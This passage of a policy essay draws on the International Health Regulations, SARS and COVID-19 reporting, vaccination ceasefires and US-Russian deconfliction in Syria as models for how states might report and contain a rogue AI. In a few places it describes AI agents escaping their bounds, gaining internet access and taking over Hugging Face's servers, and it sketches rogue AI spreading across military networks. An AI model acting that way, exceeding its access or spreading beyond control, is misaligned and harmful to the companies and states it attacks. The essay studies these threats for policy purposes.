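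China therefore had no duty under the Regulations to report severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal pneumonia that appeared in Guangdong province on November 16, 2002. The health ministry told WHO of about 300 cases and five deaths on February 11, 2003, 87 days later. That month an infected doctor travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong and passed the virus to residents and international travellers. SARS eventually infected more than 8,000 people in 29 countries and caused estimated economic losses of $30 billion to $100 billion, according to McAlarnen, Smith and colleagues (2014) in *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak*.

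The concealment continued after the first report. Chinese law treated an outbreak as a state secret until the health ministry announced it, and the government at first kept WHO's experts out of Guangdong. In early April the health minister said Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, then told journalists that one army hospital had about 60. Military hospitals did not report to the city's health authorities, so even an honest civilian count would have missed their patients. On April 20 the government dismissed the minister and the mayor of Beijing, and raised the city's total from 37 cases to 339.

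WHO's member states adopted new Regulations in May 2005, which entered into force on June 15, 2007. They cover any event that might spread disease across borders, whatever its cause.

### The decision test and the clock

Under Annex 2 of the Regulations, a government must always notify WHO of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza, and SARS. For any other event that might be of international concern, officials answer four questions and must notify WHO if at least two of the answers are yes.

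SARS is now on the list, but in January 2003 it was still an unexplained pneumonia. Late that month, a team of provincial experts described it in a report that officials classified as top secret. The table applies the later test to what Guangdong's health officials could have known then.

| Annex 2 question | Evidence in late January 2003 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Patients had severe pneumonia and had infected hospital staff | Yes |
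| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Doctors could not identify the cause | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Guangdong has heavy daily traffic with Hong Kong, but nobody knew of a case abroad | Probably |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Other countries did not yet know of the outbreak | Uncertain |

The first two answers are enough to require a report, even if the virus is unidentified and no other country has a case. The Regulations expect a state to be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours and to notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Counting from January 27, China would have had to report by January 30. That was 12 days before it did and about three weeks before the doctor's journey to Hong Kong.

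The 24-hour limit starts only when a state finishes its assessment. A separate annex requires each state to develop the capacity to assess events within 48 hours. In negotiations on amending the Regulations, Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand proposed adding a 48-hour limit to the notification article itself, according to a compilation published by WHO (2023). The adopted text leaves it out, so a government can still gain time by assessing slowly.

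WHO may use unofficial reports, from newspapers or doctors for example, without waiting for the government, and ask the state to verify them. The state must at least acknowledge such a request within 24 hours and supply the information it has. States must also tell WHO within 24 hours if they find evidence, such as an infected traveller, of a dangerous outbreak in another country. A government that hides an outbreak therefore risks having another state report it.

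Notifications stay largely confidential at first. WHO's director-general can make the matter public by declaring a "public health emergency of international concern", after consulting the affected state and a committee of outside experts. If the state and the director-general still disagree after 48 hours, the committee meets anyway, and the state cannot postpone the meeting. But WHO cannot enter a country without its permission, and the Regulations set no penalty for hiding an outbreak.

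### What a state loses by reporting

Other governments often punish the state that reports. Article 43 allows them to go beyond WHO's advice only if they have scientific grounds and no less restrictive measure would work. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, found that 47 states imposed trade and travel restrictions during the 2009 influenza pandemic, although WHO advised against them. She argues that governments used the restrictions to protect their political support at home.

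Close to a quarter of states also defied WHO's advice in the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, argues that an emergency declaration can itself prompt more restrictions, because it draws attention to the outbreak without doing more to deter them. Moon, Vaidya and colleagues (2020), in *Travel restrictions and infectious disease outbreaks*, found that the travel industry's own decisions also contributed significantly to the halt in travel. A treaty that stops governments from cutting links may not stop private companies, such as airlines, internet cable operators and cloud providers, from doing so.

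Countries can be penalized quickly for reporting an outbreak, as South Africa was in November 2021. Its scientists identified the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and its government told WHO. Britain announced a flight ban the next day, and many countries followed. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill in genetic sequencing. Dutch laboratories later found omicron in samples taken before the South African announcement, so the variant was already in the Netherlands when the bans began.

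Researchers have tried to measure how much such fears delay reporting. *Concealing Disease*, an analysis of outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, found evidence that unwillingness, as well as a lack of capacity, slows reports. In a 2026 study, *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, field epidemiologists described political and bureaucratic obstacles and shortages of staff and laboratories. Official procedures cause some delay even where a government wants to cooperate. For example, the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* requires the health ministry's approval before officials notify WHO.

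McAlarnen and colleagues examined 318 outbreaks between 1996 and 2009. They assumed that an unreported outbreak had a constant probability p of being publicly reported each day, which gives an average delay of (1 − p)/p days. The expected delay was more than a month in countries without internet users and one day where 75 in 100 people were online. Reports also came faster in countries with freer media. China's expected delay fell from 13.3 days in 2003 to 5.7 days in 2009, which means p rose from about 7% to 15%. An outbreak's chance of going unreported for 30 days would then fall from about 11% to under 1%.

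These figures probably make concealment look harder than it is. With p at 7%, a delay as long as the 87-day delay for SARS would have a probability of about 0.2%, so the model does not describe a government determined to keep a secret. The data also include only outbreaks that somebody eventually reported, and McAlarnen and colleagues excluded 52 reports of undiagnosed or unspecific illness. A new disease would start in that excluded group because, like a new kind of AI incident, it would be unidentified at first.

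The Regulations seem to have sped up outbreak reporting somewhat. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compared the timing of WHO's reports with that of reports on ProMED-mail, an email service through which health workers share news of outbreaks. It linked the new rules to a smaller gap between the two. According to the study, a sharp drop in the gap in 2003, before the rules existed, may have distorted this result. SARS may have frightened governments into reporting faster.

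### Wuhan, December 2019 and January 2020

COVID-19 tested the new rules in China, whose silence about an earlier outbreak had prompted them. On December 30, 2019, the health commission in Wuhan sent hospitals two urgent notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause. One leaked online within hours. The next day the commission published a bulletin describing 27 cases, and WHO learned of the outbreak from that bulletin and from ProMED-mail. WHO asked China for verification on January 1, repeated the request on January 2, and received information on January 3.

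China missed the formal deadlines only slightly. If the 48 hours began with the notices of December 30, a notification was due by January 2. China also missed the 24-hour limit for answering WHO by about a day. The more serious delays came before the 48 hours began, when Wuhan's doctors had already been treating patients for weeks, and after China's first reply, when the Regulations require a state to keep sending accurate details, including laboratory results.

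Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced most or all of the virus's genome by early January. A team in Shanghai published the sequence on January 11, without official permission, and the authorities shared sequences with WHO the next day. They also ordered the Shanghai laboratory to close for "rectification". China did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until January 20.

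The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's member states had requested, concluded in May 2021 that Chinese authorities could have applied health measures more forcefully in January 2020. In its view, WHO could also have declared an emergency on January 22, eight days before it did, and many countries then wasted February waiting to see what would happen.

The accounts conflict on several points:

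- The Chinese government's own history of the outbreak, published in June 2020, describes prompt and open reporting. WHO leaders praised China's openness at the time, but in recordings that the Associated Press later obtained, WHO officials complained that they were getting too little data.
- WHO's first published chronology could be read as saying that Wuhan had reported the cases to it. A later version made clear that WHO had found the bulletin on a website.
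- Taiwan, which China keeps out of WHO, says its email of December 31 hinted at spread between people by mentioning that patients were in isolation. WHO says the message only asked for information.

Individual doctors also faced punishment for speaking. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about the disease in a private chat on December 30. Police reprimanded him four days later for spreading rumours, and he died of COVID-19 in February. A central government inquiry then found the reprimand improper, and the police withdrew it. The Regulations let WHO keep an informant's identity confidential, but they could not protect doctors like Li from local police.

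### The 2024 amendments and the American departure

WHO's members amended the Regulations on June 1, 2024, and WHO lists the amended text as current since September 19, 2025. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) marks the changes. Annex 2 of the Regulations now singles out clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause, a description that would have fit both SARS and COVID-19 in their first weeks. A state that lacks the information to complete the test "should" now keep WHO informed, a change from "may" in the earlier text.

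If a government refuses WHO's help and the danger is great enough, WHO now "should", rather than "may", tell other states what it knows, while taking the government's views into account. The Independent Panel had wanted WHO to have more powers, including to publish without the government's approval and to visit outbreak sites at short notice, but governments granted neither of these. They created a committee to oversee the Regulations, but the text requires it to be "non-adversarial, non-punitive".

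The amendments also add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that requires a coordinated international response and is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so.

The United States rejected the amendments on July 18, 2025, as New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025) reported. Other states, including Italy and Israel, also rejected them. The United States left WHO in January 2026. The older Regulations may still bind it, since a state can be a party to them without being a WHO member, as the Holy See and Liechtenstein are. In practice, WHO can no longer count on American money or staff, and the largest AI power has left the best-developed system for warning other states of a spreading danger.

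A separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, has stalled over what countries get in return for sharing pathogens. WHO's members adopted it in May 2025, but states cannot sign it until they finish an annex on access to pathogens, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). Developing countries would have to share samples and genetic sequences quickly, and they want guaranteed vaccines and treatments in return. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries favour anonymous access to the sequences, which would make such guarantees hard to enforce. Talks in July 2026 ended without agreement, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* gives May 2027 as the new target.

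### Influenza in 1918

Unlike these governments, those fighting the First World War also had a reason to hide an outbreak from enemy armies. In 1918 an unusually deadly influenza spread through the armies and eventually killed perhaps 50 million people worldwide. Censors in Britain, France and Germany kept much of the news out of the papers, partly to protect morale and partly because the number of sick soldiers would have been useful to the enemy. Erich Ludendorff, who directed Germany's offensives that year, recalled hearing his staff officers report their influenza cases every morning.

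Spain was neutral and had no such wartime ban, so its newspapers reported freely when the disease reached Madrid in May and King Alfonso XIII fell ill. It became known as the Spanish flu, although it almost certainly started elsewhere. Like South Africa a century later, Spain was blamed for reporting a disease that other countries already had.

The secrecy probably hid little from the opposing armies, which had the same disease and could question prisoners. It did more harm to civilians. Formal censorship was less strict in the United States than in Europe, but American editors faced a new sedition law and strong pressure to print nothing that might hurt the war effort. In Philadelphia, doctors urged the city to cancel a parade to sell war bonds on September 28, but newspapers would not print their warnings. About 200,000 people attended. Within days hospitals were full, and some 12,000 residents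 died over the following weeks. The virus was already in the city, so cancelling the parade might have delayed many of these deaths without preventing them.

A government at war that discovered a rogue AI in its logistics network would have a similar reason to stay silent. The enemy might find the same AI on its own machines but still not know how many of the government's supply trains had stopped. The government would also have to keep the news from its own hospitals and power companies, since anything it told thousands of technicians would soon reach the enemy.

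### What an AI reporting duty could copy

Annex 2 is a useful model because two "yes" answers are enough to require a report, and officials need not know the cause. Under Gomez and colleagues' criteria, by contrast, a single early exclusion can end the inquiry. Officials using an AI version of the test might ask whether the potential harm is serious, whether the behaviour is unexpected, whether the system could reach other countries' computers, and whether other states are likely to cut connections.

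OpenAI's agents would have met this test before they attacked Hugging Face. The break-in responders found on July 5, 2026, was clearly unexpected, and the internet access another team had noticed in May meant that the agents could reach outside computers. Assuming the two teams had shared their findings, a report would have been due on July 8, after 48 hours to assess and 24 to notify. The attack began three days later.

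Three days is still too long for some AI incidents, since the takeover of Hugging Face's servers took under 13 hours. An AI reporting rule would need to require a first alert within an hour or so. Alerts that early would be based on very little evidence, so there would be many more false alarms. A confidential first stage like WHO's might make the false alarms tolerable.

An AI body could also have the right, as WHO does, to act on unofficial reports, such as those from Hugging Face and the research lab Transluce. This right would matter more between enemies, because a company or neutral country could report what neither government wanted to admit. But the best evidence of a rogue AI may exist only in one company's logs, whereas a new disease sends patients to many hospitals, where any alert doctor may notice it.

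The hardest part of the regulations to apply to a rogue AI is the protection for states that report. WHO can ask countries not to close their borders because it has usually considered closures of little use against disease, though that view weakened during COVID-19, when island states such as New Zealand closed their borders and kept the virus out for long periods. But cutting the connection to an infected network is one of the main ways to contain an AI, so no treaty could sensibly forbid it. States could instead promise to restore connections by a set date, or to help the reporting country replace damaged equipment.

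Lost trade is a smaller concern for states at war, which have usually stopped trading with each other already. A state that reported a rogue AI would mainly fear an attack while its systems were down. Health workers have sometimes obtained a pause in fighting for a vaccination campaign, but the Regulations do not offer a state any such pause in return for an honest report.

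## Vaccination and disease surveillance across front lines

Governments and rebels have repeatedly stopped fighting for a day or more so that health workers could vaccinate children. *VaxxPax* (Russell, Wise and Badanjak 2021) lists 74 ceasefires in 18 countries between 1985 and 2018 that served a vaccination campaign or a similar health measure. About 93% were mainly for children, 86% targeted polio, and 88% involved the UN. The list leaves out requests that one side refused, so it can't be used to estimate how often such requests succeed.

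In the best-known cases (El Salvador, Sudan and Gaza), a government was fighting an armed group rather than another state. Governments often avoid dealing with rebels for fear of appearing to recognize them, a concern that matters less between states. But two states would have much more computing power to lose in a shutdown than these rebels had.

### El Salvador's days of tranquility

El Salvador's government and the FMLN, a left-wing rebel movement, had been at war since 1980. In July 1984 James Grant, head of the UN children's fund (UNICEF), met President José Napoleón Duarte at the UN and suggested that, for the sake of children's health, both sides could stop fighting. The Catholic Church handled contact with the rebels. Archbishop Arturo Rivera y Damas assured Duarte that the rebels would hold their fire, and Duarte then ordered his troops to do the same.

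The talks took several months. According to documents that Aust and Goens collected in *Facilitating safe access to immunizations for children in El Salvador*, a bishop who took part recalled that each side at first thought the plan would help the other. Rebel representatives received a thorough briefing on the vaccines and passed the information to their field commanders, who could then judge for themselves whether to agree.

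The fighting stopped on three Sundays in 1985: February 3, March 3 and April 21. Health workers vaccinated 217,000 children on the first, 265,000 on the second and 241,000 on the third. Aust and Goens give a total of 720,000 children, but this probably counts many of them more than once, since the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985) reported that the whole programme covered about 400,000.

Each side suspended operations for one day at a time. The rebels let health teams into areas of conflict, and some rebels gave vaccinations themselves. The Los Angeles Times called the April truce "undeclared". The truce worked because each command gave orders to its own troops, much as in parallel containment, although the two sides had agreed on the dates through the Church.

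These "days of tranquility" continued on three Sundays a year until 1991, shortly before the war ended. Over that period the share of children immunized rose from 3% to around 80%, according to The Communication Initiative's *Breathing Space*, though ordinary clinics may have contributed. Duarte asked on the radio in 1985 why the country could not end the war if it could stop fighting for a day, but the war went on for nearly seven more years. *Pragmatically Approaching a Vaccination Ceasefire for Polio in Gaza* (Wise, Badanjak and Russell, 2024) found little evidence anywhere that vaccination ceasefires lead to wider peace talks, which may be partly why they appeal to commanders who intend to keep fighting.

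In 1987, UNICEF ran a vaccination campaign in Lebanon without formal agreements. About six months beforehand, it met with the government, the militias and the foreign forces to explain its plans, and told the press about these meetings. It could then use the public record to put pressure on any group that considered attacking.

### Sudan's guinea worm ceasefire

The longest of these ceasefires was for guinea worm, a disease that has no vaccine. People catch it by drinking from contaminated ponds, and about a year later a worm up to a metre long comes out through the skin. Cloth filters prevent infection, but someone has to take them to the villages. In 1995, many of the affected villages were in southern Sudan, where the government and rebels had been fighting for 12 years.

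Former US president Jimmy Carter, whose Carter Center works to eradicate the disease, negotiated a ceasefire. On March 27, 1995, the government announced that it would last two months, and in May both sides said they were willing to extend it to late July. Hopkins and Withers, in *Sudan's War and Eradication of Dracunculiasis*, say it lasted four months before fighting resumed, while The Carter Center's *Historic Cease-fire Gave Guinea Worm Program the Break It Needed* says about six. Both armies gave up months of operations, a much larger concession than pausing for a Sunday, though each could also use the time to rest and resupply.

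Health leaders from the two sides also met in Juba on April 27 and traded maps of the villages where the disease was present, according to the CDC's *Implementation of Health Initiatives During a Cease-Fire* (1995). By June 13 health workers had visited 2,028 villages and found the disease in at least 651 where nobody had documented it before, so the combined maps had missed many infected villages.

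The cooperation outlasted the ceasefire. The Carter Center kept collecting reports from both sides through offices in Khartoum and Nairobi, and the coordination meetings alternated between the two cities. Health workers distributed more filters in 1996, without a ceasefire, than they had during the ceasefire year of 1995. Hopkins and Withers, both of the Carter Center, nevertheless concluded that Sudan could not eradicate the disease until the war ended. In 2001 health workers could not reach some 2,500 villages that had reported cases since 1995. Two states trying to contain a rogue AI while at war could likewise reach most infected systems but not all of them.

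Sudan has been at war again since 2023, this time between its army and a paramilitary force, the RSF. Health agencies have partly divided the country between them. In a vaccination programme that Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, helped fund, UNICEF works in accessible government-controlled areas and Save the Children works in remote regions held by the RSF. This lets each side deal with an organization it accepts. But according to *Health and war in Sudan* (2026), WHO's representative said in January 2026 that fighting still made some areas inaccessible, particularly in Darfur and Kordofan.

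### Two surveillance systems in Syria

During Syria's civil war, each side monitored infectious diseases through its own system, without needing the other's permission or making concessions. In September 2012, WHO and the government's health ministry set up the Early Warning, Alert and Response System (EWARS), which covered only government territory. In 2013 the Assistance Coordination Unit, an aid body in Turkey with links to the opposition, began the Early Warning, Alert and Response Network (EWARN) for areas outside government control. The Gates Foundation and the American CDC supported EWARN.

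According to *Measles in conflict-affected northern Syria*, the opposition body created its surveillance system in response to a polio outbreak, the country's first cases since 1999. Polio had probably returned to the eastern province of Deir al-Zour by May 2013, but the Syrian authorities did not confirm it until October. *Coincident polio and Ebola crises expose similar fault lines* reports that critics accused the government and WHO's Syria office of delaying confirmation in areas that sympathized with the opposition. WHO answers to its member states and could not officially recognize the opposition, so it was poorly placed to act as a neutral observer in those areas.

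Syria's polio surveillance was weak before the outbreak. Specialists test a polio surveillance system by counting the children it finds whose paralysis has another cause. A good system should find at least two of these for every 100,000 children under 15 each year, and one that finds fewer would probably miss polio too. Syria's rate rose from 1.4 in 2012 to 4.0 in 2014, according to *Response to a Large Polio Outbreak in a Setting of Conflict*. A government could similarly test its AI monitoring by releasing harmless programs on its own networks and counting how many its monitors catch.

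Alhaffar, Abbara and colleagues (2025), in *The early warning and response systems in Syria*, compared the records of the two systems up to 2023.

| | EWARS | EWARN |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | Health ministry, with WHO | Assistance Coordination Unit |
| Area in its last years | Government-held Syria, about 13 million people | Northwest and northeast, about 7 to 8 million people |
| Reporting sites in 2023 | 1,898 | 509 |
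| Average number of cases reported per year | 1.1 million | 10.2 million |
| Busiest year | 3.1 million cases in 2021 | 13.3 million cases in 2022 |
| Sites sending complete data | Almost 90% at the peak in 2020 | 84% in 2023 |

The opposition's system reported nine times as many cases from about a quarter as many sites. Relative to population, its rate was roughly 15 times as high, although the populations changed as the front lines moved during the war. Alhaffar and colleagues suggest that EWARN may have counted some patients twice, that the north may have had more disease, and that EWARS may have missed cases where it had little access. The two systems communicated little, which made it hard to compare their records and find out which explanation was right.

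Having two systems still helped, because each could work where the other could not. The health ministry's routine reports had large gaps in Idlib from 2015 to 2018 and in Raqqa from 2014 to 2017, according to *Cutaneous leishmaniasis in Syria*, and EWARN worked in both provinces. Two hostile states could likewise each monitor their own networks for a rogue AI. An outsider with both sets of records would see more than either government, but could easily mistake a difference in how the states count infections for a difference in how many they have.

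Missed outbreaks and false alarms were both common. According to *Cholera*, officials underestimated the threat from a suspected cholera outbreak in 2015 because they insisted on laboratory confirmation, which the fighting made impossible. EWARN recorded 574 alerts between 2018 and 2024, many of which may have been false. For several diseases, it raised an alert when cases reached twice the average of the previous three weeks. Alhaffar and colleagues tested alternative thresholds based on past cases. Their best threshold for measles detected 81% of outbreaks but also raised false alarms in 37% of the periods without an outbreak. Nobody has comparable records of past rogue AI outbreaks from which to set a threshold.

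The two systems ran separately until rebels overthrew the government in December 2024. Alhaffar and colleagues expected them to merge, which suggests the division had been political rather than medical.

### The Gaza polio pauses

In July 2024, laboratory tests found poliovirus in sewage from Gaza, where Israel and Hamas had been at war for nine months. On August 16, Gaza's health ministry confirmed that the virus had paralysed a ten-month-old child. WHO and UNICEF asked all parties for a seven-day pause to vaccinate more than 640,000 children under ten.

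*Polio vaccination campaigns in conflicts* (Sabahelzain, Agha and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how Israel and Hamas came to agree, although nobody has published a full record of the talks. WHO's local office negotiated with the Israeli military body that handles civilian matters in Gaza, while UN channels and humanitarian intermediaries talked to Hamas. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, reportedly pressed Israel to allow the pauses. On August 29 WHO announced a preliminary agreement.

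Israel and Hamas agreed to pause fighting for polio vaccination from 6 a.m. to 3 p.m. for three days at a time, first in central Gaza, then in the south and finally in the north. Israel had rejected a general ceasefire until Hamas released its hostages, but it accepted these pauses separately. The campaign vaccinated about 559,000 children between September 1 and 12, according to IPS's *The Health of Gaza is Dependent on Humanitarian Pause* (2024). It did not reach children outside the pause zones.

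Polio vaccination takes two doses, so the agencies needed the pauses again. The second round began on October 14 with pauses of six hours, according to The Irish Times' *UN agencies sound warning over second round of polio shots* (2024). It reached 442,855 children in central and southern Gaza, 94% of the target there, UNICEF USA (2024) reported. On October 23 the agencies postponed the campaign in the north because of intense bombardment, mass evacuation orders and the lack of assured pauses, leaving 119,279 children there waiting for a second dose.

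Vaccination resumed on November 2, but the northern pause now covered only Gaza City, according to WHO and UNICEF's *Polio vaccination campaign to resume in northern Gaza* (2024). The campaign reached more than 550,000 children. Israel and Hamas had kept to the first agreement for less than two weeks, and by the second round Israel's offensive in the north had taken priority over a pause there.

Israel had its own reasons to help. Only about 1% of its children had missed their polio vaccine, but they were concentrated in a few communities, and news reports put their number at 175,000 or more. The army offered vaccinations to soldiers returning from Gaza. After an outbreak in 1988, an Israeli laboratory had begun testing sewage from Israel, the West Bank and Gaza under a joint warning system. Despite the campaign, an unvaccinated 17-year-old in Jerusalem was diagnosed with polio in December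 2024, and tests were still finding the virus in the area's sewage in 2025.

Sabahelzain and colleagues then ask why the same argument did not work for water. Clean water and working sewers would also have kept disease from spreading to Israel, but proposals to build a ceasefire around them stalled. Vaccinators leave after a few days, whereas repair crews need continued access to pipes and pumping stations. No army can raise or lower the spread of a disease at will to put pressure on an enemy, but Israel could use water this way because Gaza received much of its drinking water from Israel through three main pipes. In March 2025, Israel threatened to reduce or cut off the water unless Hamas freed the remaining hostages. Israeli officials also argued that such supplies helped fighters.

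### Vaccinators under suspicion

Armed groups have also stopped vaccination because they thought it served their enemies, and in Pakistan one campaign did. In 2011 the CIA used a fake hepatitis B vaccination campaign in its search for Osama bin Laden. The Pakistani public learned of it that July, and the Pakistani Taliban used the story in propaganda against vaccines and health workers.

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) compares children of different ages across districts to estimate the damage, and finds that vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39%. Because the method compares groups of districts, these figures don't measure the fall for Pakistan as a whole. An earlier version instead reports a fall of 12% to 20% for each standard deviation of support for Islamist parties. By either measure, the damage was greatest where people were most likely to believe the Taliban.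 It was also greater among girls than boys, according to Medical Xpress (2021).

In 2012 the Taliban banned vaccination in parts of Pakistan, and gunmen began attacking vaccinators. Armed escorts then made some communities even more suspicious. In 2018 the Taliban in Afghanistan stopped house-to-house vaccination in areas they controlled, fearing that vaccinators would gather intelligence for airstrikes. Vaccinators who visit every home learn who lives there. A technician inspecting an enemy's data centers for copies of a rogue AI would learn far more, and an intelligence agency would be much more tempted to send a spy in that role.

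### Whether AI containment meets the same conditions

The successful campaigns dealt with a threat that neither side could aim at the other. They required short pauses in the fighting with a clear end, used an operator both sides trusted, and put the armies at little disadvantage. A rogue AI is at least partly the same kind of threat, provided both sides accept that nobody controls it. The two sides need not be in equal danger to cooperate, since polio threatened Gaza much more than Israel. But a rogue AI would do more harm to the state that depended more on computers, and that state's enemy might decide to wait.

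A pause to contain an AI would be much harder to keep short than one for vaccination. A vaccination team knows when its work will end, but nobody could promise how long it would take to find every copy of an AI. If we assume, for illustration, a 3% chance each day that one side breaks the agreement, a three-day pause has a 91% chance of holding (0.97³), while a 30-day pause has only a 40% chance (0.97³⁰). The Gaza vaccination agreement was already in trouble in its second round.

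Vaccination can also succeed without reaching every child. If each infected person would infect R others in a population without immunity, an outbreak shrinks once more than 1 − 1/R of the population is immune. If R is 4, that threshold is 75%. Containing an AI by shutting down computers requires stopping every copy if one surviving copy can start again.

A software patch would come closer to a vaccine. If the AI spread through a single flaw, each state could patch its own machines within days without switching them all off. In the simple case above, patching more than three-quarters of them would make the outbreak shrink. Both sides might accept that, though an army that used the same flaw to spy on its enemy would lose that access. The AI might also find another flaw, which would leave the patched machines exposed again.

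An operator trusted by both states would be hard to find. UNICEF and the Carter Center had experienced staff, and parents and commanders could see what those staff were doing. No AI organization has a comparable record of working on both sides of a war. The people who best understood the rogue system would probably work for a company in one of the warring states. After the CIA's fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan, the other state would have good reason to turn them away.

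The biggest obstacle is that a shutdown would weaken a state's military. Vaccinating children only requires an army to pause for a few hours, but a rogue AI runs on networks, data centers and power plants that the military also uses. In this respect, a shutdown is more like cutting off Gaza's water than running the polio campaign. A state could refuse to restore a shared connection until its enemy made concessions, much as Israel threatened to withhold water.

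Some information might be easier to exchange. The maps that health leaders traded in Juba showed where people were sick and left out troop positions. Enemies could start with a similar list of hospitals, water companies and other civilian systems that the AI had infected, leaving out anything their armies used. The list would help technicians on both sides recognize the AI, but it would omit the military machines where copies might survive longest.

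## Hostile militaries against Islamic State in Syria and Afghanistan

In Syria, the American and Russian militaries both kept bombing, whereas vaccination campaigns had needed armies to stop fighting for a few hours. The two militaries practiced what soldiers call deconfliction, exchanging just enough information to avoid hitting each other without becoming allies.

The United States had been bombing Islamic State in Syria for a year when Russia sent its own aircraft in September 2015. Russia intervened to keep President Bashar al-Assad in power, while the United States wanted him to go, and many of the early Russian strikes hit rebels the United States supported. Destroying Islamic State was nearly the only aim the two governments shared. Because they were not at war with each other, fighting a common enemy was easier for them than it would be for two states in open conflict.

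### What the memorandum exchanged

The relationship began when a Russian general walked into the US defense attaché's offices in Baghdad and demanded that American aircraft stop flying over Syria, according to *Collision Avoidance* (Weiss and Ng, 2019). On October 20, 2015, the two defense ministries signed a memorandum on flight safety. It required crews to fly professionally and use agreed radio frequencies. It also covered drones, obliged aircraft to keep a "safe distance" and set up a backup telephone line on the ground, as Inside Defense's *U.S., Russia sign Syrian airspace agreement* reported. The Pentagon withheld the text at Russia's request, according to DW.

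Ferdinando's *U.S., Russia Sign Memorandum on Air Safety in Syria* reports that the memorandum created no zones of cooperation and provided for no sharing of intelligence or targets. Russia said it wanted more, and Vladimir Putin complained that month that his officials had asked the Americans which targets were certainly terrorists, and then which places Russia should avoid bombing, but had received no answer to either question. Answering the second question would have shown Russia where the American-backed rebels were.

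The line connected the American air operations center in Qatar with Russia's Khmeimim air base in Syria. Two native Russian speakers interpreted for the Americans. They handled 10 to 12 calls a day in August 2017, according to VOA's *As Syria War Tightens, US-Russian Military Hotlines Hum*, and 15 to 20 by October, according to The Washington Times (2017). Colonels did most of the talking. Military Times' *US increases use of deconfliction hotline with Russia amid pending operation* (2017) reported that generals occasionally joined in as the two campaigns converged.

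An ultimatum in 2017 showed that the phone line for air operations was not enough. The Russian commander telephoned General Stephen Townsend, who led the American coalition, and gave him 48 hours to leave al-Tanf, a small base in southern Syria. Townsend asked whether the Russians wanted to talk or to fight, and the commander chose to talk. A young airman on night duty in Qatar interpreted the call. Townsend then set up a separate cell for ground operations, with four interpreters and an officer who specialized in Russia. Robert Hamilton, the first officer to run the cell, describes these events in the Stanley Center's *The Weirdest War* (2022). He explains that both militaries could follow aircraft on radar, but nobody had a full picture of the dozens of armed groups on the ground. States looking for a rogue AI would similarly lack a full picture of where it was.

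### Twenty-seven minutes at Deir ez-Zor

On September 17, 2016, American, British, Danish and Australian aircraft attacked a group of men near the Syrian city of Deir ez-Zor whom planners believed to be Islamic State fighters. The men were almost certainly Syrian government troops. The planners had followed a vehicle for hours after wrongly deciding that it belonged to Islamic State. When its occupants met the men on friendly terms, the planners assumed the men were Islamic State too. An intelligence analyst wrote in a chat room that the people on screen "can't possibly be ISIL", another name for the group, but the warning never reached the officers in charge.

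Before the strike, the Americans used their phone line to the Russians to announce one for the first time. According to Air Force Times, the Americans gave a location three kilometres from the real one, which may be why the Russians did not object.

Once the bombs were falling, the Russians realized what was happening and called back. Their usual contact was on the other side of the base, and they waited for him rather than give the message to the colonel who answered. The official inquiry, summarized in U.S. Central Command's *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016), put this "critical delay" at 27 minutes. The coalition stopped as soon as it understood, but 15 of the 37 strikes took place during the delay, so a message passed on at once could have prevented about 40% of them.

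An American spokesman had given a slightly different account in the first days. VOA reported him as saying that the first call was hard to understand and that the strikes ended within five minutes of the second. Military Times' *U.S. examines airstrikes said to have hit Syrian troops* (2016) adds that the officer who took the daily Russian calls was away because nobody expected another. Pellerin's *U.S. Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr Az Zawr Investigation* reports that investigators using video could confirm 15 deaths, while the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, counted more than 80.

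The Russians had reason to hurry, because bombs were killing their ally's soldiers. They seem to have waited 27 minutes for their usual contact, either out of habit or because they did not trust a stranger with the message. Regular contact between the same two people builds confidence, but it can make the hotline useless when one of them is unavailable. A rogue AI could spread a long way in 27 minutes, so each side would need to staff an incident channel at all hours with several people whom the other side had already agreed to accept.

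### The suspensions of 2017

Russia twice announced in 2017 that it was suspending the arrangement. In April, the United States used the line to warn the Russians before firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after a chemical attack. Russia then said it would stop using the line. Some press reports described it as shut, but communications continued, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Russia to track coalition planes in Syria, halts US hotline* (2017), and by late May the two militaries were using it more than before.

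The second announcement came after an American fighter shot down a Syrian jet on June 18. The jet had dropped bombs near the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish and Arab force that the United States backed against Islamic State. The next day Russia's Defense Ministry said it had "ended its interaction with the US side", according to TASS's *Russia cuts deconfliction channel with Washington after US downs Syrian jet* (2017). The ministry also threatened to track coalition aircraft west of the Euphrates as targets.

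Within hours, General Joseph Dunford, America's most senior officer, said that the two sides had just been using the line. RFE/RL's *Pentagon Says Russia Still Using Crisis Hotline To Avoid Clashes In Syria* reports that a spokesman confirmed on June 23 that it was open and in use. According to the Washington Examiner's *US says it's still talking to Russia over the Syria deconfliction hotline* (2017), he also strongly implied that Russia had used it to announce six cruise missiles it was firing into Syria. There may have been a short gap in the calls, and nearly all the evidence comes from American officials, who wanted to look calm. But no account shows the calls stopping for more than a few days, and Weiss and Ng conclude that neither side actually shut the line down.

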